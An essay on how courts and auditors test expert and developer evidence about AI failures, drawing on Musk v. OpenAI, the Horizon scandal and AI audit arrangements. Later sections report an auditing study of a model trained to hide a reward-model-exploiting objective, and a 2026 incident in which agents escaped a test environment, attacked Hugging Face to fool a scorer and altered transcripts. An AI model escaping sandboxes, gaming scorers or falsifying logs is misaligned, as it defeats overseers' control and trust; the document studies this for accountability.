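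The first three opinions could help the jury because the case was about a charity's purpose. A juror who understood why AI might be dangerous, and why companies might neglect the danger, could better judge why OpenAI's charitable commitments mattered. Russell did not need to inspect OpenAI's safety tests to explain this. In the records case, an expert who had never seen Monday's update could explain how updates can change an agent's behaviour, but this would not prove that Monday's update had done so.

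The problem with the fourth opinion was its numbers. OpenAI's lawyer told the judge that Russell had put the risk to humanity at 1 to 3 per cent a year for ten years, which would compound to roughly 10 to 26 per cent. Musk's lawyers said the figures were industry leaders' estimates, cited only to support Russell's view that the risk existed. Since Russell did not adopt them, nobody in court could have explained how anyone had arrived at them. Gonzalez Rogers held that an expert may not simply pass on what others have said.

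Her order left some doubt about whether Russell could mention catastrophe without giving odds. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, prepared a slide that mentioned it without odds and argued that she had barred only the numbers. Piedmont Exedra reports that she then barred any discussion of catastrophe or extinction because the trial was about a charitable trust, not AI safety. She added that a federal court might one day hold a trial on AI safety, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

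A strict supporter of open testing might have let Russell give the fourth opinion and let OpenAI's lawyers ask him where the probabilities came from. But OpenAI had also argued that the testimony could make jurors fear for themselves and their families, and that fear is hard to remove by questioning the witness.

Gonzalez Rogers was more generous to Musk's damages expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan. Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* reports that Wazzan attributed 50 to 75 per cent of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions and concluded that Musk could be owed between $79 billion and $134 billion. OpenAI (2026) argued in a court filing that nobody could replicate or test his calculations. The judge said at the March hearing that she did not find them particularly persuasive (Capacity, 2026), but she admitted them. Wazzan had explained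 the four factors behind his estimate, and she ruled that OpenAI's complaint about cherry-picking affected only the estimate's weight.

The two rulings are easier to reconcile if the test is whether the witness can defend the opinion under questioning. OpenAI could question Wazzan about each of his factors, but Russell could not have defended probabilities that other people had produced. But Musk had no other evidence of damages, and according to PYMNTS's *Musk’s $134 Billion Claim in OpenAI Case Questioned by Judge*, Gonzalez Rogers remarked that excluding Wazzan would end the trial. Judges may admit a weak opinion partly because the case would fail without it.

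Russell testified on May 4, at a rate of $5,000 an hour, according to AP. He told the jury that making AI safe was an unsolved scientific problem and that the race to build AGI magnified the risks. On cross-examination, he agreed that the same financial incentives would apply to Musk if his company Tesla was developing AGI, Local News Matters reports. This answer didn't contradict his opinion, but it made the opinion less useful to the side paying him.

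The verdict does not show what the jurors thought of any of this, because they found on May 18, after two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict form did not require jurors to consider the merits of a claim they found was filed too late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. Musk's side said it intended to appeal but had not filed a notice when that article appeared. His competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending, and the judge had appointed a mediator in July.

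### Reports that a company commissions

The same order stopped OpenAI's witnesses from telling the jury about an independent investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, carried out after the board dismissed Altman in 2023 and then reinstated him.

Musk had objected that the findings were hearsay and that OpenAI had disclosed privileged material selectively. The judge's stated reason was to avoid a second trial about the investigation. Jurors who hear the word "independent" may assume that someone trustworthy has already settled the matter, and to counter that, Musk's lawyers would have had to examine how the firm worked, whom it interviewed and what it left out.

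Suppose the developer in the records case hires a law firm, and the firm's report clears the update. The report may help the board decide what to fix. But if a court followed the OpenAI ruling, the developer could not use the firm's reputation as a substitute for evidence. It would have to call the people who tested the update and give the clinics the testers' data. By relying on the report in court, the developer could also lose its legal privilege over the notes and interviews behind it.

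A company should therefore decide at the start what an investigation is for. It could ask its lawyers for confidential advice and separately hire engineers who keep their data and agree to testify. If it combines the two, it may be unable to use the resulting report at trial, even though it can announce the report to the press.

The ruling was one judge's decision about one trial, and the parties could ask her to reconsider if the other side raised the subject. It also concerned a company that wanted to use an investigation in its own favour. An unfavourable report raises different questions, because US courts often allow an opponent to use statements by a company's agents against the company.

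### How opponents test an opinion

Disclosure comes first, because nobody can ask about a tie or an instruction they have not heard of. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that David Schizer, a former law school dean who testified for Musk on how non-profits should operate, told the jury that he charged $1,500 an hour and had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 so far. A fee gives the jury a reason to look harder at the choices that helped the payer, though the jury can't tell from a fee which sentence of a report is wrong.

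The instructions an expert receives can reveal more than the expert's fees. If the clinics' lawyers ask an expert "Could the update have caused this?", the expert may write an accurate report that never considers the deployer's change to the agent's instructions. In England, an expert's report must state the substance of all material instructions. Even where US federal rules protect an expert's conversations with lawyers, the other side can find out which facts or data the lawyers supplied and which assumptions they asked the expert to make.

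In US federal cases, the other side usually cannot learn the opinion of an expert whom the lawyers consulted but decided not to call. English courts can narrow this gap in disclosure when a party wants to replace its expert, by giving permission on condition that the party hands over the first expert's report.

Cross-examination lets the opposing lawyer question the witness and follow up on evasive answers. The lawyer can attack the expert's competence, assumptions, method or reasoning, but some of these attacks are more useful than others. OpenAI's lawyer tried to discredit Schizer by pointing out that he knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he didn't need to know about it to say what a charity's board should do, which was a good answer given the subject of his testimony.

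Schizer's assumptions were a better target for challenge. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and had falsely said that it did not need one. Schizer said that no board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. A jury that did not believe the assumed facts would have little reason to rely on that opinion. In the records case, an expert who says that the developer's testing was inadequate should have to say which tests she assumed the developer had skipped and who told her so.

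Judges also keep cross-examination relevant. Gonzalez Rogers barred questions about family litigation involving one of Microsoft's experts because it had nothing to do with his qualifications or opinions.

An English court can order the opposing experts to meet in private, usually without lawyers, and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. Their discussion cannot be referred to at trial unless the parties agree, so an expert can concede a point without a lawyer using it against them.

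Suppose the clinics' expert finds 2 wrongful deletions in 10,000 runs of the old model and 40 in 10,000 runs of the new one. The developer's expert runs the same tasks and finds 1 with the old model and 3 with the new. When the experts compare notes, they discover that the clinics' expert used the instructions in force on Thursday night, while the developer's expert used the earlier ones. Without that comparison, a jury might conclude that one of them is incompetent or dishonest.

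| Wrongful deletions in 10,000 runs | Earlier instructions | Thursday's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 2 |
| New model | 3 | 40 |

Both sets of results were correct. On these tasks, neither the update nor the new instructions had much effect alone, but together they made deletions far more common. The experts can agree on this and leave the court to decide who should have tested the combination.

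In **concurrent evidence**, or "hot-tubbing", the experts testify together before the judge. The method developed in Australia, and English civil courts can also use it. The judge works through a list of disputed issues, often taken from the joint statement, and asks each expert to comment on the other's answer. The lawyers can then ask questions. If the developer's researcher says a line in the log is a routine warning, the clinics' expert can disagree at once, whereas in an ordinary trial the judge might not hear the reply for days.

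The procedure needs a well-prepared judge, and a confident speaker may dominate a more careful one. A 2016 study for the Civil Justice Council, an English advisory body, found that judges who had used the procedure were largely in favour of it. Their approval is encouraging but does not show that they reached more accurate decisions.

### Testing an audit

Public inquiries have some of these tools. In a UK statutory inquiry, the inquiry's own lawyer asks most of the questions, and lawyers for other participants usually need the chair's permission to ask theirs. An audit may have only disclosure, through rules such as those in Illinois that require auditors to list their conflicts. It has no opposing side, so it lacks cross-examination, joint statements and concurrent evidence. The auditor and the developer are often the only participants, and both may be content with a favourable report.

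Outsiders could look for mistakes if the auditor published the test tasks, the agent's instructions, the result of each run and the scoring code. A reader might notice, for example, that none of the test databases contained duplicate records, which the agent was supposed to tidy up. The auditor could replace real patient records with invented ones and show vetted reviewers any material that would be dangerous to publish. Illinois only requires developers to publish a summary and a redacted report, which may not contain enough for such a check. Publishing the data also would not help if nobody had the time or incentive to read it.

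Written replies allow people with an incentive to test the opinion to respond to it. Companies under audit often see a draft and correct it, which shifts the report in their favor, so customers and deployers should be able to respond as well. The auditor could publish their replies with an answer to each, much like the written submissions that parties make to the National Transportation Safety Board. This is weaker than cross-examination because an auditor who gives a vague answer does not have to face a follow-up question.

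A second team can repeat the work by rerunning the first team's tests, which catches coding mistakes, or by designing its own tests for the same question. If the first team mistakenly used the agent's earlier instructions, rerunning its tests would reproduce the wrong answer. Newly designed tests might avoid that error, especially if the second team has not seen the first team's conclusion.

Repeating an audit with a fresh design may cost as much as the original, so a regulator could do so only for a random sample. Repeating one audit in ten would add about 10 per cent to the total cost, and every auditor would know that their audit might be repeated. The audit contract could also require the lead auditor to testify if the report later matters in court. That would address part of the problem OpenAI had with its law firm's investigation.

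### When the other side cannot pay

The main objection to open testing is that it works only if the other side can afford an expert and examine the system. Musk, the world's richest person, was suing two of the world's most valuable companies, so his trial is a poor guide to what would happen to a group of clinics. The trial also didn't show what happens when an expert needs access to an AI system, because Russell could give his opinions without examining OpenAI's models.

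Some parties may be unable to afford an expert to help them test the other side's opinion. Schizer's estimate of his earnings implies between 200 and 250 hours of work. At Russell's rate, 60 hours would cost $300,000. If the clinics had spent $400,000 rebuilding their records, an expert at that price would cost three-quarters of what they hoped to recover, and in the United States each side usually pays its own costs even if it wins. The clinics might settle for a small sum or go to trial without an expert. Their lawyer could still cross-examine the developer's safety researcher, but would not know which tests to ask about. The court might then treat her opinion as tested even though no one had really tested it.

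Supporters reply that excluding the researcher would give the clinics neither money nor access to the model. The clinics have to prove their case, and they may need her knowledge more than the developer does. Supporters say a judge could better correct the imbalance by letting the developer offer her opinion only if the clinics' expert had received the same logs and both versions of the model in time to use them. US federal courts already have a related sanction, since a party that fails to disclose required information normally cannot use it at trial.

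Claimants can also share the cost of an expert. If 40 clinic groups had suffered similar losses, a $300,000 expert would cost each $7,500. When there are few claimants, a court could appoint an expert or order both sides to share one.

The reply is persuasive about admission, but it includes the concession that a right to cross-examine is not enough. Open testing also depends on a judge willing to order access and somebody who can pay for the work. A single clinic with an unusual loss may have neither. The court could still hear the developer's researcher, but it should give her opinion less weight than one that a competent opponent had tried and failed to refute.

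## Can an outsider learn enough to explain a failure?

If no outsider can learn enough to find the cause of a failure, a decision-maker has to hear from the developer's staff, even if they have a stake in the answer. If outsiders can find the cause when given the right access, the case for relying on staff is much weaker, and the dispute is then about who gets that access and on what terms.

### Seven advantages

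Cen and colleagues studied lawsuits over AI and other automated systems, and identified seven things that developers and deployers usually have and claimants lack.

| Advantage | What it would allow in the records case |
|---|---|
| The model: its weights, its outputs or a way to query it | Running the old and new versions on the same tasks |
| Data used in training and testing | Finding examples that taught the model to delete old files |
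| Documentation of design decisions | Learning why engineers changed the model and which tests they dropped |
| Logs of the system in use | Seeing what the agent did on Thursday, and whether it did the same to other customers |
| Expertise | Knowing which records to ask for and noticing a weak answer |
| Compute (processing power) | Running each version thousands of times |
| Infrastructure, such as search and testing tools | Rebuilding the agent's working environment |

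Arguments about access usually concern models and data, but the last three items can matter as much. When news publishers sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright, OpenAI set up two virtual machines on which the publishers' lawyers could search its training data for their articles. The New York Times said the programs and search results on one machine disappeared after more than 150 hours of work. It blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed improper handling of the machine. The publishers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny nearly 500 million statements, which OpenAI called unreasonable. The two sides appear to have compromised by having OpenAI search for the publishers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles, which could miss an article that another site had paraphrased. The publishers had access to the data throughout, but they had to work with OpenAI's tools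 and knew far less about the data than OpenAI did.

Evidence can also be deleted before anyone requests it. In a Canadian case, software displayed visa applications to immigration officers in spreadsheets, which the authorities deleted daily. The government described the software as a display tool that left every decision to the officer, and the court found the officers' working notes and a risk indicator irrelevant. The deployer in the records case might similarly argue that the agent's inner workings do not matter because an employee supervised it.

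### Evidence needed to get evidence

A claimant who wants access usually has to show a court why it is necessary, but the best proof of that is often in the material the claimant wants to see. Cen and colleagues use the term "privatization of proof" for this situation, in which a company controls the evidence and can demand a justification that only the evidence would supply.

Suppose the clinics ask for both versions of the model, and the developer answers that its published description and its own test results are enough. The clinics suspect that the update changed how the agent treats old files, but they cannot demonstrate this without both versions. If they overcome this first objection, the developer can argue that the request would expose trade secrets or other customers' data, or would cost too much. Courts often accept such arguments, and refused access in 21 of 24 disputes over the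 source code of one DNA-analysis program. Getting the two versions would be even harder if the clinics sued only the deployer, because the developer, as a non-party, would be better protected against orders to produce evidence.

Something similar happened in Michigan, where software wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. In *Cahoo*, a lawsuit over that system, the claimants' independent expert could not get the access needed to examine it. The state had itself reviewed about 22,000 of the automated fraud findings and reported that 93 per cent were wrong. Investigators can use a count like that to prove that a system failed without examining its inner workings, but they cannot use it to identify the rule or data responsible.

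Some claimants avoid the problem by choosing a claim that does not depend on the cause. Patients' families sued the insurer UnitedHealth over a tool that predicted how much care people needed. They relied on the company's promise that physicians would make decisions about care, so their contract claim could go ahead before anyone had explained the model. Similarly, if the deployer had promised the clinics to keep backups, the clinics could sue over the missing backups without knowing why the agent issued the command.

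### Substitutes and a three-part test

Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. A party that cannot get the model's weights may learn the same thing by querying the model many times, if it also has good documentation and enough compute. Where the documents are too sensitive to share, logs and data may support the same conclusion. A judge can therefore ask what the claimant is trying to prove and look for the least risky combination of access that would let the claimant prove it.

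They propose a test for judges in three steps:

1. **Is there a gap that access would close?** The judge compares what each side has under the seven headings. The request fails if the claimant could already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the other side has.
2. **Is the request proportionate?** The judge compares it with a baseline, the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the legal claim.
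3. **Is there a safer substitute?** The company may offer a different combination, or safeguards such as supervised testing. The substitute must serve the claimant's purpose equally well and must not have a worse ratio of benefit to risk. A company that cannot bear any disclosure may instead let the court draw an unfavourable conclusion from its silence.

The second step is a comparison of ratios. A request passes if

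$$\frac{\text{benefit of requested access}}{\text{risk of requested access}} \geq \frac{\text{benefit of baseline access}}{\text{risk of baseline access}}$$

The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access independently. The risk is the company's possible loss multiplied by its likelihood.

In the records case, the baseline might be permission to query both versions with Thursday's instructions. Imitating this access might cost the clinics $600,000, and granting it might carry a 1 per cent chance of a leak that would cost the developer $3 million. The risk is then $30,000, and the ratio of benefit to risk is 20. Adding the results of the developer's pre-release tests might raise the benefit to $900,000 and the risk to $40,000, a ratio of 22.5, so that request would pass. The weights might cost $100 million to reproduce, but with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 billion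 loss, the risk is $10 million and the ratio is only 10, so a request for copies of them would fail.

But if the chance of a leak were 0.4 per cent, the ratio for the weights would be 25 and the clinics would get them. Nobody can measure such a small probability accurately, and the developer would supply most of the evidence about it. The cost of reproducing something is also a poor guide to its usefulness, since the clinics' expert may have no use for weights that were expensive to train. Cen and colleagues rely on the third step to correct an overestimated benefit, because the developer can offer something narrower that works as well.

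The first step has a milder form of the circular problem, because a judge has to decide whether the clinics could prove their claim with the developer's evidence before anyone outside the developer has seen it. The judge could order a small sample first, as a US court did in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment case about emails on backup tapes that were expensive to restore. The clinics might start with 500 runs of each version and ask for more only if the results differed.

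### An experiment with a planted objective

Experiments can partly settle how far one kind of access can replace another. The most directly relevant one is reported in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue an objective it would not disclose, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

The objective was to exploit flaws in a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the language model on invented documents about such flaws, including a supposed preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of the flaws. It also began to exploit others that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores, not just a set of habits.

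The four teams had three days to find the model's objective and did not know how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams could examine the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its answers, and did not find it.

The successful teams provoked the model into odd behaviour and searched the training data for an explanation. They also used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features that people can often recognise. For instance, a feature that is active when the model adds chocolate to a recipe may also be active on training documents about reward models, so an investigator knows which documents to read.

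This is good evidence that people who did not build a model can explain its behaviour, but weaker evidence about which access they need. Only one team worked without the weights and data, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. The other three had both, so the result does not show which mattered more. Those three also had an unusual advantage, because the training data contained documents describing the flaws that the model exploited. The developer in the records case is unlikely to have trained its model on documents that describe deleting patient records.

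In later work, AI agents did the investigating. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an automated investigator had solved the same puzzle in 13 per cent of its attempts, and that the rate rose to 42 per cent when another agent combined the findings of many attempts. *AuditBench*, published in 2026, extended the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty. The automated investigator did best with tools that only queried the model, especially ones that used other models to write varied prompts. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but several that worked well alone did not make the investigator more successful. Planted behaviours were harder to find when the researchers had taught them through examples of conduct rather than through documents.

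Queries can be enough for some faults, so the 2025 result does not mean that outsiders always need the weights. How the fault got into the model affects the outcome as much as the investigator's tools do. But all these investigators knew that someone had planted something for them to find.

### Outsiders investigate a real incident

The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was harder for outsiders to explain. The agents were being tested on hacking when they escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, METR proposed independent investigations of such incidents. Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Ideally,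 they could also order ablations, experiments in which the developer retrains a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour goes away. METR acknowledged that a full investigation might take months.

OpenAI then let in two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had a total of six days on the premises to investigate seven agreed questions. They took no payment, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied a more comprehensive set, which METR (2026) credited with greatly strengthening the report.

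The transcripts changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 automated actions in its own forensic analysis, and early accounts said the agents were trying to steal the exam answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and already had a way to generate the answers. About 700 agents had joined the attack after finding a message board that others had set up. Someone who saw only what arrived at Hugging Face could have described the attack in detail and still been wrong about its purpose.

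The investigation also shows the limits of spending six days inside a company. The agreed questions did not cover earlier incidents from training, so the investigators could not trace how the agents had acquired these tendencies. They could not query the internal model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI paid for their computing, worth roughly $400,000 at public prices, which few claimants could afford. There was too much text for three people to read, so they relied on AI to analyse it, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. At least one of these AI analyses understated how deceptive an agent had been.

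### What each kind of access would show about the deleted records

If the clinics can see only the model's outputs, their conclusions depend on which versions they can query. By the time they hire an expert, the public model may have changed again. By testing it, the expert could show that this kind of agent sometimes deletes records it should keep, but not that Monday's update made any difference. With both versions and Thursday's instructions, the expert could repeat the earlier comparison, which found 40 wrongful deletions in 10,000 runs, and show the update's effect without inspecting the model's internals or training data.

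She would need the logs to connect that result to Thursday night. They should contain the agent's instructions, its permissions, the files it had read and the commands it gave. She might find that the agent had been merging duplicate patients, or that a tool had returned an error just before the deletion. She could then rerun the situation with the new version and see how often it deleted the records. The developer would probably have to remove private information from other customers' logs before she could search them for similar deletions.

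Logs are not always accurate. In the Hugging Face incident, agents had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and Wijk and colleagues found small alterations of this kind in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked. The clinics' expert should therefore compare the agent's log with the database's record of the commands it received, because a different system produces that record.

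Weights and training records become important when someone asks why the new version behaves differently. A search of the training data might find thousands of examples that rewarded the model for leaving a folder tidy, which would suggest a cause. The developer could test it with an ablation, retraining the model without those examples. If wrongful deletions then fell from 40 to about 3 in 10,000, that would be strong evidence for the suspected cause. Only the developer is likely to have the compute and tools for this, but an outsider could still specify the experiment, check that the developer had carried it out properly and interpret the result.

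To judge whether normal testing would have caught the fault, the expert also needs the test plan, the test results, records of the discussions that led to the release, and interviews with staff to learn what nobody wrote down.

### Evaluators inside the company

In an essay on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators the kind of access the company's employees have, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that month. If both companies fully kept these promises, insiders would lose much of their advantage in knowledge.

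Anthropic began this arrangement with METR in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what a company and its evaluators understand about the company's systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (2026) describes the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

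OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, objected that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One of the four, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

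Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that short pilots with narrow questions fell well short of Altman's pledge. None of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, and who had worked closely on the Hugging Face inquiry, also saw the terms as a retreat.

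#### Who decides what to publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both said in September that evaluators should control their findings, but as late as October 5 the companies were seeking strict editorial control, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared evaluators would pass secrets to rivals, and one proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods and conclusions. It kept a right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

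Redactions can be extensive even when the evaluator is free to reach any conclusion. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence removed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what was speeding up Anthropic's research would help others go faster too, increasing the risks that worried METR. He added that the assessment was separate from the embedded-evaluator programme, but the same conflict between secrecy and checking will arise there.

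A reader of such a report has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement if METR is competent and has less reason to favour the company. A court would probably want more. It could let the opposing lawyers and experts read the redacted material in confidence to challenge the opinion.

#### Whether they are still outsiders

Six people who work in a company's offices every day may come to see its problems as their colleagues there do. METR's team has some protection against this because its members work for a separate organisation and publish under its name. Even METR researchers who deal with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This restriction protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents METR colleagues who might notice a mistake from checking the evidence.

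Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and agree the scope of the work with them. Kalkar and colleagues worry that as evaluation on such terms becomes normal, it will mainly serve developers' purposes.

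Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, is harder to regard as an outsider. Anthropic pays it directly for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture may learn as much as METR does, but its opinion would deserve closer scrutiny for the same reason an employee's would.

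An embedded team could be very useful in investigating the deleted records. It could start work on Friday morning, already knowing how the developer tests its updates, and ask the engineers what they had changed. But under terms like METR's it could not read customer data, and the log of what the agent did on Thursday night is full of patient records that belong to a customer's customer. The team could compare the two versions on invented databases, but to explain the deletion it would need the deployer and the clinics to hand over the log, or a court to order them to.

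## What happened when developers testified about their own systems

When outsiders cannot get the logs or the model, a court may have to rely on what the developer's own people say about them. Few public records yet show an AI developer's employee explaining a failure in court. The fullest records of developers testifying about their own systems concern Horizon, an accounting system used in British post offices, and TrueAllele, an American program that analyses DNA. In a third case, a data scientist at Anthropic gave written evidence about how to sample the company's records.

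Horizon is conventional software and TrueAllele is statistical software. An engineer with the code for such a program can usually reproduce an error and find the instruction that caused it. Nobody can reliably do this with a language model, so the two cases are a poor guide to how accurately an AI developer's staff can explain a failure. They are more useful as examples of what happens when the side that calls the witness also controls the records and chooses the questions, which could easily happen in a case about an AI system.

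### Horizon and the trial of Seema Misra

The Post Office, which the British government owns, began installing Horizon, a system developed and maintained by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office made the branch's operator repay it, and it prosecuted many of these operators itself for theft or false accounting. UK courts convicted about 1,000 people in the period that a public inquiry has been examining, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*.

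Seema Misra ran the branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, until January 2008, when auditors found about £74,000 missing. She admitted false accounting to hide the shortfalls but denied stealing anything. No direct evidence showed that she had taken money, so the theft charge depended heavily on Horizon's figures being right.

Her expert, Professor Charles McLachlan, described several ways the shortfall could have arisen without theft. Badly designed screens could have led staff to enter the wrong amounts. Horizon could have processed transactions incorrectly, or other Post Office systems could have sent wrong figures to the branch's accounts. McLachlan could not show that any of these explained the missing money, and the records that might have settled the question belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office.

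In November 2009 the prosecution asked for a Fujitsu employee to answer McLachlan in a witness statement. According to a hearing transcript, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *27 June 2024* (2024), the job went to Gareth Jenkins, an engineer who had worked on Horizon for many years, because Fujitsu could not find anyone else. Fujitsu had recently decided to stop using him for prosecutions, probably, he thought, because he was busy with a new version of the system. Jenkins received no briefing on the case and never saw McLachlan's first report. He commented on the second by typing his remarks into the text, as he normally did when reviewing a document.

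#### The question about known problems

On 5 February 2010 the Post Office's lawyer, Jarnail Singh, asked that Jenkins's statement mention any problems with Horizon that Fujitsu knew of, or make clear that there were none. Jenkins replied to Fujitsu's lawyer and another colleague, but not to Singh. He wrote that he was "reluctant to make a clear statement" because he knew of a problem that had made Horizon lose transactions. That problem would have left traces in the event logs, but nobody had checked the logs for West Byfleet. Fujitsu's lawyer had told Singh the same afternoon that it was surprising the Post Office had not requested the branch's transaction data, which Fujitsu had normally supplied in earlier cases.

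Jason Beer, the inquiry's lawyer, pointed out that the question covered every branch and everything Fujitsu knew, not just what Jenkins himself knew. Jenkins said he had thought he could comment only on a particular branch once he had its data. Beer suggested that even then the logs would not have been enough, because Jenkins would also have needed the branch's calls to the helpdesk and Fujitsu's internal fault reports from the period of the alleged theft. Jenkins accepted that he would probably have had to do further research. He had expected someone else to deal with the helpdesk calls because he specialised in software, not hardware, and he did not think he had ever answered Singh's question.

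A developer's employee can therefore know a system very well and still lack the information to say whether it is reliable. In the records case, the safety researcher might know Monday's update thoroughly without having read other customers' complaints to the support desk.

#### Pressure on the wording

Jenkins told the inquiry that the Post Office "clearly wanted me to say that everything was perfect", but that he did not think he had said so. He described bursts of emails and phone calls, unclear requests, and the same person repeating a question he had already answered. He said his discomfort with the pressure was one reason he had consulted Fujitsu's lawyer.

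Post Office staff had intervened more directly in an earlier case. In 2006 Jenkins drafted a statement for the prosecution of Noel Thomas, who ran a branch on Anglesey, that described system failures as normal occurrences. A Post Office manager objected that this wording might support Thomas's claim that Horizon was to blame. The final version omitted the phrase, so its readers could not have known from it that Jenkins had first written something more helpful to the defence.

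#### What the jury did not hear

Before Misra's trial in October 2010, Jenkins examined transaction data from part of her time at the West Byfleet branch. He told the jury about a fault that had affected a branch at Callendar Square in Falkirk, and said he had found no sign of it at West Byfleet. The jury convicted Misra of theft. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and those of 38 other operators.

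Nobody told the jury about another fault, which Jenkins had analysed that September. At about 60 branches, the accounts appeared to balance on the operator's screen while the Post Office's central records still showed a discrepancy. Notes of a meeting about the fault included a warning that it could affect court cases in which operators were disputing Horizon's figures. Post Office lawyers received an account of the fault three days before Misra's trial but did not pass it to the defence.

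The fault occurred only in the new version of Horizon, so it could not have caused Misra's shortfall. But disclosing it would have given McLachlan a proven example of Horizon getting a branch's accounts wrong, and given Misra's lawyers a much better reason to demand Fujitsu's fault reports. It was also relevant to the prosecution's claim to the jury that Horizon was a robust system in use at thousands of branches.

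### Jenkins's answer

In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that Jenkins had breached his duty as an expert witness by failing to mention faults he knew about. The Post Office stopped using him as a witness. According to *Closing Submissions on Behalf of Gareth Jenkins*, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the Post Office didn't ask what its own lawyers had done wrong.

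Jenkins's lawyers argue that the Post Office never instructed him as an expert. No investigator or prosecutor explained an expert's duties to him or told him that they applied. His statements were in the standard form for evidence of fact. They did not set out his instructions or the material he had received, and they lacked the declaration in which an expert accepts a duty to the court. He testified in person only at Misra's trial, where nobody asked him why these things were missing.

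The prosecutors disagreed about what sort of witness Jenkins was. Warwick Tatford, the barrister who prosecuted Misra, admitted to "muddled thinking" on the point. The head of the Post Office's criminal lawyers had regarded Jenkins as someone with expertise who happened to be giving evidence. Singh appeared to say in evidence that he had treated Jenkins as a fact witness but that the court had treated Jenkins as an expert.

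Jenkins said he had not thought of himself as in McLachlan's position, because he worked for Fujitsu and was effectively part of the prosecution team. Asked whether he had really thought he was part of that team at the time, he said he probably had, because the Post Office's lawyers treated him that way.

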